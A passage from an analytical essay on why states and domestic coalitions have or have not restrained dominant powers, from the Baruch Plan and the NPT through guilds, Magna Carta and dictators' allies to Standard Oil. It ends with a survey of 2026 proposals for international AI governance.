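
- an international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest;
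- violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto;
- once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

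Historians have argued about whether the offer was sincere. Baruch added the clause on the veto against the advice of Acheson, who expected it to make the plan fail. The United States would have kept its bombs until late in the process, and it tested two more in the Pacific that July during the talks. In August Congress barred the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb.

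Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, well before Baruch presented his plan. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of that programme, doubts that any version of the plan would have persuaded Stalin to give it up. Barton Bernstein blamed both the American and Soviet governments, because neither was willing to take the risks that the other thought essential.

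Bernstein's reading fits the evidence best, because the order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's terms, foreign inspectors would have learned where the closed Soviet Union had its mines and factories while the United States could still bomb them. Gromyko's terms required the United States to destroy its only bombs before it had any means of finding a secret Soviet programme. Even a sincere American government faced a commitment problem, since its scientists would still have known how to make more bombs if the deal broke down.

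The proposal came three years before the first Soviet test, but no agreement followed. By the mid-1980s the world's nuclear arsenals held about 70,000 warheads. The two superpowers did accept limits on their missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on restraining other countries than themselves. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), Cameron argues that arms control was partly a way for the superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both feared such challenges could lead them into war. The NPT let only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, the other members were promised that they would get help with civilian nuclear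 energy and that the five would pursue disarmament. Argentina called this bargain "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

Fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than experts had feared. After India's test in 1974, the CIA estimated that ten more countries had the means and motive to build them. According to an essay republished by the history site Bunk, only three built them: Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its six warheads.

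None of these three countries was a compliant member of the treaty when it acquired nuclear weapons. Pakistan never signed, South Africa joined after it had given up its bombs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no state has built nuclear weapons while it was subject to the treaty and its inspections. That record is impressive, but the most determined governments could stay out of the treaty or leave it.

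Coe and Vaynman's model helps to explain why the treaty is far easier to check than a ban only on turning nuclear material into weapons. Inspectors concentrate on the material needed for a bomb, which comes from fairly few plants that are large and work slowly. Turning that material into weapons is small-scale work that is easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, and inspectors would have to visit many military bases to check for it.

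American pressure was also a major reason that nuclear weapons did not spread further. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, stop work towards a bomb. The treaty gave Washington a standard to enforce, but that standard might not have been enough without American leverage over these allies. Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures cannot fully separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of American pressure.

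Iraq shows how badly efforts to restrain weaker states can go. It had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969 and still came close to building a bomb before its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. UN inspectors then spent years looking for what remained. Saddam Hussein obstructed them most at his palaces and at the agency that hid his weapons programmes and also protected him. Coe and Vaynman show that he had reason to fear the inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed spies on the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence that the programmes continued, and the United States invaded in 2003.

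Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Iraq War would not have happened if Iraq could have safely given inspectors full access. That seems too confident, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Even full access might not have produced a lasting deal. But the case shows that a weak state may hide its lack of weapons if the inspectors' governments want its ruler dead.

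The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came after five countries had built nuclear weapons, but early enough to stop most weaker states from doing the same. It let the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals, as they had intended. The treaty has lasted more than half a century and has about 190 members.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and soon ordered the American stockpile destroyed. His advisers thought that germs were unreliable on a battlefield and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that poorer countries might copy any biological weapons the United States kept. This made it easy for the United States to sign the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of violating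 it could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but soon greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that seemed to make vaccines and other medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them.

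Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited it. The United States, Britain and Russia then agreed to exchange visits, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped within a few years.

The lack of inspection probably made cheating more attractive as well as easier. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the treaty gave them no way to check.

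Members of the convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and American defences against germ weapons. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this kind of deadlock. A fermenter that grows vaccine strains can also grow anthrax, and inspectors would have to look so closely to tell the difference that they would also see a great deal else. The convention still has no inspectors. Lawyers generally treat its terms as covering new techniques, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains, so it has kept some legal reach as biology has changed.

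The Soviet Union, which had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost at once. The treaty may have restrained other governments more, since very few are now suspected of having such weapons, but most never wanted them. The United States and Britain gave up weapons they valued little, and for nearly two decades they did not know that their main rival was expanding its own program.

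### Two failures in 2026

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. From 2011 it allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, though it said it would respect the limits.

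New START expired on 5 February 2026. In their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was still no dialogue by August. Russia had offered to keep the limits for the time being, but the United States wanted a better treaty that included China.

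Each side has its own account of who was to blame. Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused the United States of wanting to act without constraints. He said it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and convert some bombers to carry nuclear weapons again, as Mamrov (2026) reported in *Гатилов* for Russian state television. He had an obvious interest in saying so. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

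The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first meeting of its kind. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". However, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement. The statement also had no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three were more specific about their own interests, calling for state officials to have immunity from the International Criminal Court, AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reported.

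China has hundreds of warheads while the United States and Russia have thousands, so limits that would seem equal to one government would seem unfair to another. Trump said China had offered to stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. In a small change that may matter later, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

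The NPT fared little better in May, when diplomats from 130 states met in New York for its regular review but could not reach the consensus needed to adopt an eight-page statement. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president never put the text forward for adoption because he could see it would fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement.

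The NPT remains in force whether or not its members can agree on a statement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional dispute also caused each of the two earlier failures, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such disputes. Avoiding them would make agreement easier, but Iran's complaint is about the treaty's basic bargain, since a state that accepts inspectors expects them to make it safer. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, found that members are more likely to comply when they see that others have complied. A failed conference is therefore less dangerous to the treaty than one or two members building a bomb.

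### What separates the cases

| Agreement | Balance of power among the main parties | How hard was cheating to hide? | Cost of giving the weapon up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Two equals and three weaker powers | Very hard | Moderate, since all kept large fleets | Held until 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | One monopoly | Fairly easy without inspectors | Very high for both superpowers | Never agreed |
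| NPT, 1968 | Five nuclear powers restraining the rest | Fairly hard with inspectors | None for the five, low for most others | Mostly held |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Two equals | Easy | Low for the United States, high for the Soviet Union | Soviet Union cheated at once |
| New START, 2010 | Two equals and a rising third power outside | Hard while inspections lasted | Low, since both kept large arsenals | Expired in 2026 |

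Equality makes disarmament agreements easier because each party can give up the same thing and neither has a lead to lose. But states have also agreed to disarm when one of them was dominant. The European Leadership Network (2024) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 dates from a period of American hegemony. The convention has inspectors, and its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, including the American one. The United States was willing to give up its chemical weapons, despite its dominance, because it had other weapons that it thought more useful.

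How much a state expects to lose by giving up a weapon seems to matter more than its rank. When the loss is small, as it was for Nixon, a state may comply without being monitored. When it is large, other states must be able to detect cheating in time to respond. The Soviet biological programme shows the danger of assuming that a rival values a weapon as little as you do.

These conditions can also change after the signing. Japan accepted a limit of 60% of American naval strength in 1922 but found it intolerable twelve years later. New START set equal limits for the United States and Russia, but China's rise made those limits less attractive to the United States. An agreement between equals therefore needs a way to adjust when the balance shifts, and neither treaty had one that worked.

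Five or six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. They do show that strong states sometimes accept limits, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all accepted some and kept to many of them. But none of these states gave up a weapon that it alone possessed and thought decisive. The only serious offer to do so was the Baruch Plan, which the United States made knowing that its monopoly would not last.

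## Coalitions against rulers inside a society

In 1946 the United States could keep its atomic bombs because no other state could make it give them up. Few rulers are as secure at home, because a king or a dictator needs people to collect his taxes and guard his palace, and they can turn on him. These domestic cases matter because a ruler, a faction or a company can be dangerous as well as a state, and many worries about AI concern the companies that build it.

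The evidence is also different. Anthropologists have lived with small groups and seen how the members deal with bullies. Historians can follow a bargain between a king and his subjects through centuries of documents. Political scientists have recorded how hundreds of dictators lost power, a much larger sample than the handful of would-be conquerors in European history.

### Followers who dominate their leaders

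In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that small societies without chiefs stay equal because members who dislike being dominated combine against anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, since the followers dominate the leader.

Boehm's main evidence was a survey, first published in 1993, of what ethnographers had written about 48 small societies around the world. He looked for descriptions of how people treated a leader or strong man who overstepped. The survey included societies other than hunter-gatherers, as he explains in an extract in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*. People usually responded with criticism, ridicule and disobedience. If these failed, the group might depose the man, move away from him, expel him or kill him.

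The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari desert used both the mildest and the harshest of these sanctions, ridicule and killing. The anthropologist Richard Lee, who lived with them in the 1960s, found that they mocked a good hunter's kill as skinny and worthless to keep him from thinking of himself as a chief. They also told him that when a man named /Twi had killed several people, the others ambushed him and shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared the responsibility.

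Such coalitions have an easier task than the six states facing a hegemon. A band of thirty people may include eight men with weapons, and a poisoned arrow lets the weakest of them kill the strongest. No man is as strong as two or three of the others together, and none has stored wealth to hire guards. People also meet every day and can sound each other out before they act. The main danger is that the dead man's family will take revenge, so a group sometimes asked one of his relatives to kill him.

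Boehm's inference that humans had lived this way for tens of thousands of years before farming is much less certain. Recent hunter-gatherers mostly live on land that farmers did not want, and many have long traded with their neighbours or worked for them. Some hunter-gatherers were far from equal. On the Pacific coast of North America, fishing peoples had hereditary nobles and slaves, and about 34,000 years ago people at Sungir in Russia buried two children with thousands of ivory beads. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that societies of that period probably varied widely.

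The survey has a selection effect too. Where a strong man made himself chief, his society stopped being egalitarian and was no longer the kind Boehm was studying. Most ethnographers also had not set out to record failed attempts at domination. The survey is good evidence of how small groups restrain the strong, but it can't show how often they succeed.

### Why one merchant's boycott fails

Medieval merchants could not threaten the ruler of a foreign port with violence, but they could stay away, and they had reason to because rulers often broke their promises to protect foreigners. In the English town of Boston, in or shortly before 1241, a Flemish merchant accused a local trader of failing to repay a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat the lender and five others, put them in the stocks and robbed the rest.

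Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) asked why the fear of losing trade did not stop such abuses, and what a guild could add to that deterrent. Their model has one ruler and many small merchants, and invented numbers can illustrate how it works.

Suppose *x* merchants visiting a port together do business worth 200*x* − *x*² a year. The total peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The market is then full, so losing one merchant lowers the total by only 1. The ruler taxes trade at 10% and spends half of the tax on protecting the merchants. He values each year's income at 60% of the previous year's, so all his future income is worth 1.5 times one year's income to him.

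If the ruler leaves one merchant unprotected, he saves 5. The merchant never returns, so the ruler loses 5% of 1 every year, but that is worth less than 0.08 to him in all, so he will cheat. Greif and his co-authors proved that at the most profitable volume of trade, he will cheat however patient he is. The loss of a few of the merchant's friends as well doesn't change this much. With 100 merchants, nine would have to leave before the ruler lost by cheating one, and with 10,000 smaller merchants, 82 would.

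A guild can call all the merchants away, and the ruler would then lose his net income of 500 a year, worth 750 in all. If the probability that the guild notices an abuse equals the share of merchants abused, here 1%, the ruler's expected loss is 7.5, more than the 5 he saves by abusing them.

But merchants are tempted to break a boycott, and a boycott that half of them ignore is a weak threat. If 50 merchants came back, each would do business worth 150 instead of 100, because they would face less competition. They could also trust the ruler to protect them, since each would now be too valuable to lose.

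| What happens after the ruler cheats one merchant | What he saves | What he can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Only that merchant stays away | 5 | Less than 0.1 |
| The guild calls a boycott and half the merchants break it | 5 | 1.9 |
| The guild calls a boycott and everyone obeys | 5 | 7.5 |

So the guild also needs power over its own members. In a later version of the argument, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif explains that a guild often controlled trade in its home town, so a merchant who lost his membership lost a profitable privilege. Flemish rules of 1240 forbade other merchants to let a man who had broken a ban sell, lodge, eat or store his wool with them, and set a fine of five shillings for anyone who disobeyed.

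Genoa was just as strict. It banned trade with the Persian city of Tabriz after the ruler there seized Genoese goods in 1340. Three years later, a merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and came home through Tabriz. His father had to justify the journey before Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because he had carried no merchandise.

Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reworked the model and concluded that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but did not need such punishments, or any other internal means of enforcing a boycott.

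### The German towns against Bruges

The history of the Hansa fits the original model fairly well. The Hansa was an association of merchant guilds from about 70 German, Dutch and Baltic towns and many smaller ones, and its merchants had an office in Bruges, the great market of Flanders. In 1280 they and most other foreign merchants left for a nearby town in protest at their treatment. Two years of negotiation produced a new agreement. Bruges then kept its promises to the Italians and Spaniards but ignored those it had made to the Germans. The German office could give orders only to the merchants who were in Bruges at the time, so it could not stop others from coming in their place.

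The towns learned to discipline each other in a quarrel with Norway. In 1284 Norwegians plundered a German ship, and the German towns cut off exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway. They stationed ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. When Bremen refused to take part, the others shut its merchants out of every German office abroad. Norway ran out of food and paid compensation. In a second boycott of Bruges, from 1307 to 1309, the Germans acted without the other foreigners and still won.

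By the 1350s the Hanseatic towns were demanding compensation for losses their merchants had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1358 the Hansa declared a new boycott and threatened any town or merchant that broke it with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered trading privileges to Kampen, which was outside the Hansa, and to Cologne, a member. Kampen accepted, but Cologne refused. Grain grew scarce in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all the Hansa's demands, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*.

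The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie rejects the wider theory. In *Social Capital and Collusion* (2003), she and Roberta Dessi argue that most merchant guilds were local bodies that never traded abroad, so they cannot have arisen to restrain foreign rulers. A large port usually had half a dozen rival foreign guilds. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. Smugglers, some from Hanseatic towns, weakened even the boycott of 1358.

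Ogilvie argues that guilds existed mainly to make money from privileges, and that they shared this money with the rulers who granted the privileges. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, adds that merchants owed their safety mostly to public authorities. In 1148 the ruler of Champagne promised to protect everyone who came to his fairs, whether or not they belonged to a guild, because attacks on merchants would ruin him. Guilds could also be dangerous. In 1162 about 1,000 members of the Pisan guild in Constantinople attacked 300 Genoese, and the fighting lasted two days.

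Greif replies that a guild that only exploited rulers and customers would have reduced trade, and that powerful rulers would not have invited it in. Trade in Bruges flourished for decades after the settlement of 1309. But other examples support Ogilvie. After the Hansa won exclusive rights over the fairs of Skåne, in what is now southern Sweden, English and Dutch merchants withdrew and the fairs shrank. When the Norwegian crown began to cut the Hansa's privileges in Bergen after 1440, trade grew.

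These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different periods. Greif accepts that the Hansa later used its strength to crush competitors. The Hansa had gained its rights in Skåne by defeating the king of Denmark in a war that ended in 1370, only ten years after Bruges gave in. The boycotts show that many weak parties can discipline a stronger one if they can punish deserters, and that the same power lets them exploit others afterwards. Unlike the subjects of a bad king, the merchants could also take their business elsewhere.

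### Magna Carta and the settlement of 1689

In the spring of 1215, a group of English barons rebelled against King John, who had taxed them heavily to pay for a failed war in France. They captured London, and in June he agreed to Magna Carta, which limited his power to tax, imprison and seize property.

The barons knew that John might break his word as soon as their army went home, so the charter set up a committee of 25 barons to enforce it. If the king wronged anyone and did not put it right within forty days, the committee could seize his castles and lands until he did, which meant that the only penalty was another civil war. The barons kept hold of London as security, which gave John grounds to say that they had not kept their side of the deal. At his request the Pope annulled the charter in August, and by the autumn the two sides were fighting.

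The rebels offered the throne to Prince Louis of France, who landed with an army in May 1216 and soon held much of the south-east. John died that October. His son Henry was nine, and Henry's guardians reissued the charter in November, without the committee of 25, to win the barons back. Many rebels changed sides, and Louis went home in 1217. In 1225 Henry issued the charter again in exchange for a tax. This bargain worked better because the king now wanted something he could not easily take by force.

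Later kings confirmed Magna Carta dozens of times, which suggests that people valued it and that kings kept breaking it. The conflict was worst in the 1640s, when king and Parliament fought a civil war. After the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II and his brother James II weakened their opponents, the Whigs, with the Tories' help. James, a Catholic, then turned on the Tories by giving offices to Catholics in defiance of the law. In Weingast's terms, he gave up divide and rule and wronged both groups at once.

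Even then, the English relied on foreign help to remove James. Parliament had granted him customs and excise revenue for life in 1685, and he used this money to keep a large army, which easily crushed a rebellion that year. In June 1688 seven leading Whigs and Tories invited William of Orange, the Dutch leader and James's son-in-law, to intervene. He landed in November with about 15,000 men. Some of James's senior officers deserted, and in December James fled to France. Parliament offered the throne to William and his wife Mary together with a declaration of rights, which became law in 1689 as the Bill of Rights.

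| | 1215 | 1689 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act if the king broke the agreement | 25 barons, by seizing his castles | Parliament, by refusing money |
| The king's income | Largely his own lands and feudal rights | Taxes, some of which Parliament granted for only a few years |
| The king's army | Men he could summon or hire | Illegal in peacetime without Parliament's consent |
| The foreign army | Came after the agreement had collapsed, and lost | Came before the agreement, and its leader became king |
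| The king who had caused the revolt | Stayed in power | Fled |

In 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave the standard account of why the later settlement lasted. They argued that the crown could now make believable promises, because it needed Parliament's consent to raise money and Parliament had shown that it could replace a king. Charles II had stopped paying his bankers in 1672, but after the settlement lenders were more willing to trust the crown. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates fell.

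Economists have raised several objections:

- Gregory Clark looked at returns on land and other private investments over several centuries and found no sign that 1688 had made property safer.
- Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and rose and fell with wars.
- David Stasavage found that the state's credit depended on which party was in power. It was better under the Whigs, many of whom were lenders themselves, so Parliament's new powers were not enough without a majority that wanted to use them well.

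War also explains much of Parliament's new importance. William had wanted England's help against Louis XIV, and the long war that followed forced him to ask Parliament for money every year. Parliament has met every year since 1689. A king at peace with a large income of his own might have called it as rarely as James did, even with the Bill of Rights in force.

A single case isn't enough to separate these causes, but the timing suggests that they had different effects. The Dutch army removed James, which the rebels of 1685 had failed to do. His successors' need for money kept them within limits long after the Dutch troops had left. The settlement benefited English Protestants with property, but in Ireland, William's army defeated James's supporters, and new laws barred Catholics from Parliament and from buying land.

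### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on every dictator who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008. He found 316 who lost power other than by natural death or a regular procedure such as an election, and he could tell how it happened for 303 of them.

| How the dictator fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
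| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The coalition that brings down a dictator is usually a small group of ministers, party leaders and officers who already share his power. They have weapons and know each other, so a crowd in the street has to be enormous to be as dangerous to him.

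The table leaves out dictators who died in office or handed over power in an orderly way, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a given ruler is to fall. It may also understate the importance of protest, because in some cases insiders may remove a ruler because the public has made him a liability. In February 2011, huge crowds in Cairo demanded that Hosni Mubarak resign, but the army pushed him out, and a researcher could reasonably record this as either an uprising or a coup.

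Coups have become rarer since the Cold War. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz suggest that this is partly because Western powers' aims changed when the Cold War ended. They also extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that the share of autocrats ousted by revolts had risen from 4% to 12%, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*.

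Removing a dictator also does not necessarily end the dictatorship. In 1964, insiders replaced Nikita Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev but kept the Soviet system. Svolik's figures show that coalitions often bring down strong rulers, but many of those coalitions only wanted to take the ruler's place.

### When a ruler can no longer be removed

Most dictators begin as the first among equals, and their allies want to keep it that way. No court can enforce a dictator's promise to share power, so the allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow the dictator. Svolik calls such an overthrow an allies' rebellion, after the right to rebel that Magna Carta gave the barons.

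The threat weakens if the ruler moves gradually. Suppose a rebellion would succeed 60% of the time, and the plotters die if it fails. The ruler replaces one loyal ally's general with his own man, which lowers the chance of success to 55%. Few people would accept a 45% risk of death over one general. After six such steps, the allies have far more to complain about, but the chance of success is only 30%, so they have even less reason to act. They may also be unsure what the ruler is doing, because dictators work in secret. And a plotter who misjudges the others' mood is in great danger.

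Svolik distinguishes between contested autocrats, whom their allies can still threaten, and established autocrats, whom they cannot. Stalin became an established autocrat through the purges of the 1930s. Most rulers never become established, because their allies stop them or someone else removes them first. Those who do tend to rule for a long time and lose power for reasons unrelated to their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising backed by NATO's air forces overthrew Muammar Gaddafi.

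Regular meetings, written rules and fixed terms can help a ruler's allies by making a grab for power obvious to all of them at once. But *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) concludes that such institutions work only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Svolik's main example, in a 2012 book, was China, where leaders after Deng Xiaoping accepted limits of two five-year terms. Xi Jinping took over the Communist Party that same year. He removed rivals in an anti-corruption campaign, had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018, and began a third term as party leader in 2022. Svolik's theory can explain this, since the rules failed after the balance of power among the leaders had shifted. But the case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a limit can still be enforced.

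Elected leaders who undermine democracy are easier to stop, at least while elections still count. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) identifies 27 such episodes in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them the leader left office before completing the change to authoritarian rule, and in 15 of those 20 the successor halted or reversed the damage. Six leaders lost elections, including Viktor Orbán of Hungary in 2026, and six more left because of term limits. Protests seldom removed anyone directly, and impeachment did not work.

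An election solves several of a coalition's problems. Everyone acts on the same date, a secret ballot protects those who take part, and voting takes little time, so opponents need much less courage than a plotter in Stalin's court did. Opposition parties still have to unite behind few enough candidates to win. Delay does harm here too, because these leaders spent an average of nine years in office and left their successors with weakened courts and agencies. Only Nicaragua and Venezuela became fully authoritarian, but some of the other leaders are still in power, so that number may rise.

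### The break-up of Standard Oil

Companies can dominate a market in much the same way, and their rivals have similar trouble uniting against them. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Early in 1872, he and a few other refiners made a secret deal with the railways. The railways would raise freight rates for everyone and pay part of the increase to those refiners. When the deal leaked, oil producers in Pennsylvania refused to sell to the refiners involved. Their boycott held, and the railways gave up the plan within weeks.

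By then Rockefeller had used the threat of it to buy 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland. The producers next tried to raise the price of crude oil by agreeing to pump less, but too many of them kept drilling, and the agreement soon collapsed. In 1879 a group of independents opened a pipeline to the east that did not depend on the railways. Standard Oil bought shares in the pipeline company and in 1883 agreed with it to divide the market. By then Standard refined about 90% of American oil. Much like Qin, it had bought some rivals and made separate terms with others.

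Governments could act against Standard Oil whether or not its rivals stayed united. Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company out of the trust in 1892, but the business reorganised in New Jersey, which had friendlier laws. The federal government sued in 1906 under the Sherman Act, an anti-monopoly law of 1890, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 parts. Rivals and journalists had supplied complaints and evidence for years, but it took a court with the power to enforce its order to break up the company.

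The breakup of Standard Oil came late, after new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had brought in competitors such as Gulf and Texaco and the company's share of refining had fallen to about two-thirds. Its shareholders received stock in all the new companies, and Rockefeller became richer as the price rose. The two biggest successors, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999 with the approval of federal regulators. The remedy also depended on a government that was stronger than the largest company in the country and willing to act against it.

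## What states and companies have agreed on AI, and what they propose

The American government could break up Standard Oil because the company was subject to its laws. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, and no higher authority governs those two states. Anyone who wants to limit what the two states do with AI has to suggest who could impose the limits.

| Proposal | Who would join | Whom it would restrain | How it would be enforced |
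|---|---|---|---|
| Global framework | All UN members | Everyone | Independent oversight |
| Treaty against superintelligence | The United States, China and as many others as possible | Everyone, including non-members | Tracking of chips, inspection, and force as a last resort |
| Deal between Washington and Beijing | The two leading states | Each other | Each could stop complying if the other did |
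| Coalition of democracies | The United States and its partners | Their own companies, and rivals such as China | Tests before release, and export controls |
| Coalition of middle powers | States that do not lead in AI | The United States, China and their companies | Trade restrictions, then sanctions |
| Pacing by companies | The leading developers | Themselves | Reputation, and perhaps later law |
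| Mutual deterrence | Nobody needs to join | Any state that tries to gain a monopoly | Sabotage |

### Rules for everyone

On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He cannot compel them to agree, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to take over the effort. Four days before his appeal, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

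In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The United States is unlikely to join.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and would put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twenty times the upper limit to train GPT-4 in 2022. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much computation as GPT-4.

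Members would track AI chips and keep all but small clusters of them in monitored facilities. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. The research ban is needed because better methods weaken a limit on computing by letting developers achieve more within it. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, after three years a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ operations what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today.

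The draft also allows members to seize the chips, sabotage the work or destroy the data centres of a state that pursues superintelligence anyway. MIRI admits that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### A deal between the two leaders

An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures, and MIRI's treaty could not work without such an agreement. The American government has sought something much more modest. A week before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to set up a channel for the two countries to warn each other of AI risks and to exchange standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix.

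Warnings and shared tests could help if Katzke and Futerman are right that each state prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, because each government would then mainly need reassurance about the other. If each state would rather win, these measures would reduce the danger of accidents but not slow the race.

Other countries would have little say in such a deal. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on keeping nuclear weapons from others than on giving up their own, and two countries leading in AI might find the same.

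### Coalitions that leave someone out

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed domestic and international rules for AI in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under the domestic rules, independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, or automated research that would speed up the other three. Amodei compares this to regulators grounding unsafe aircraft.

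Abroad, he wants democracies to coordinate their rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access. He treats participation by all countries as a longer-term aspiration.

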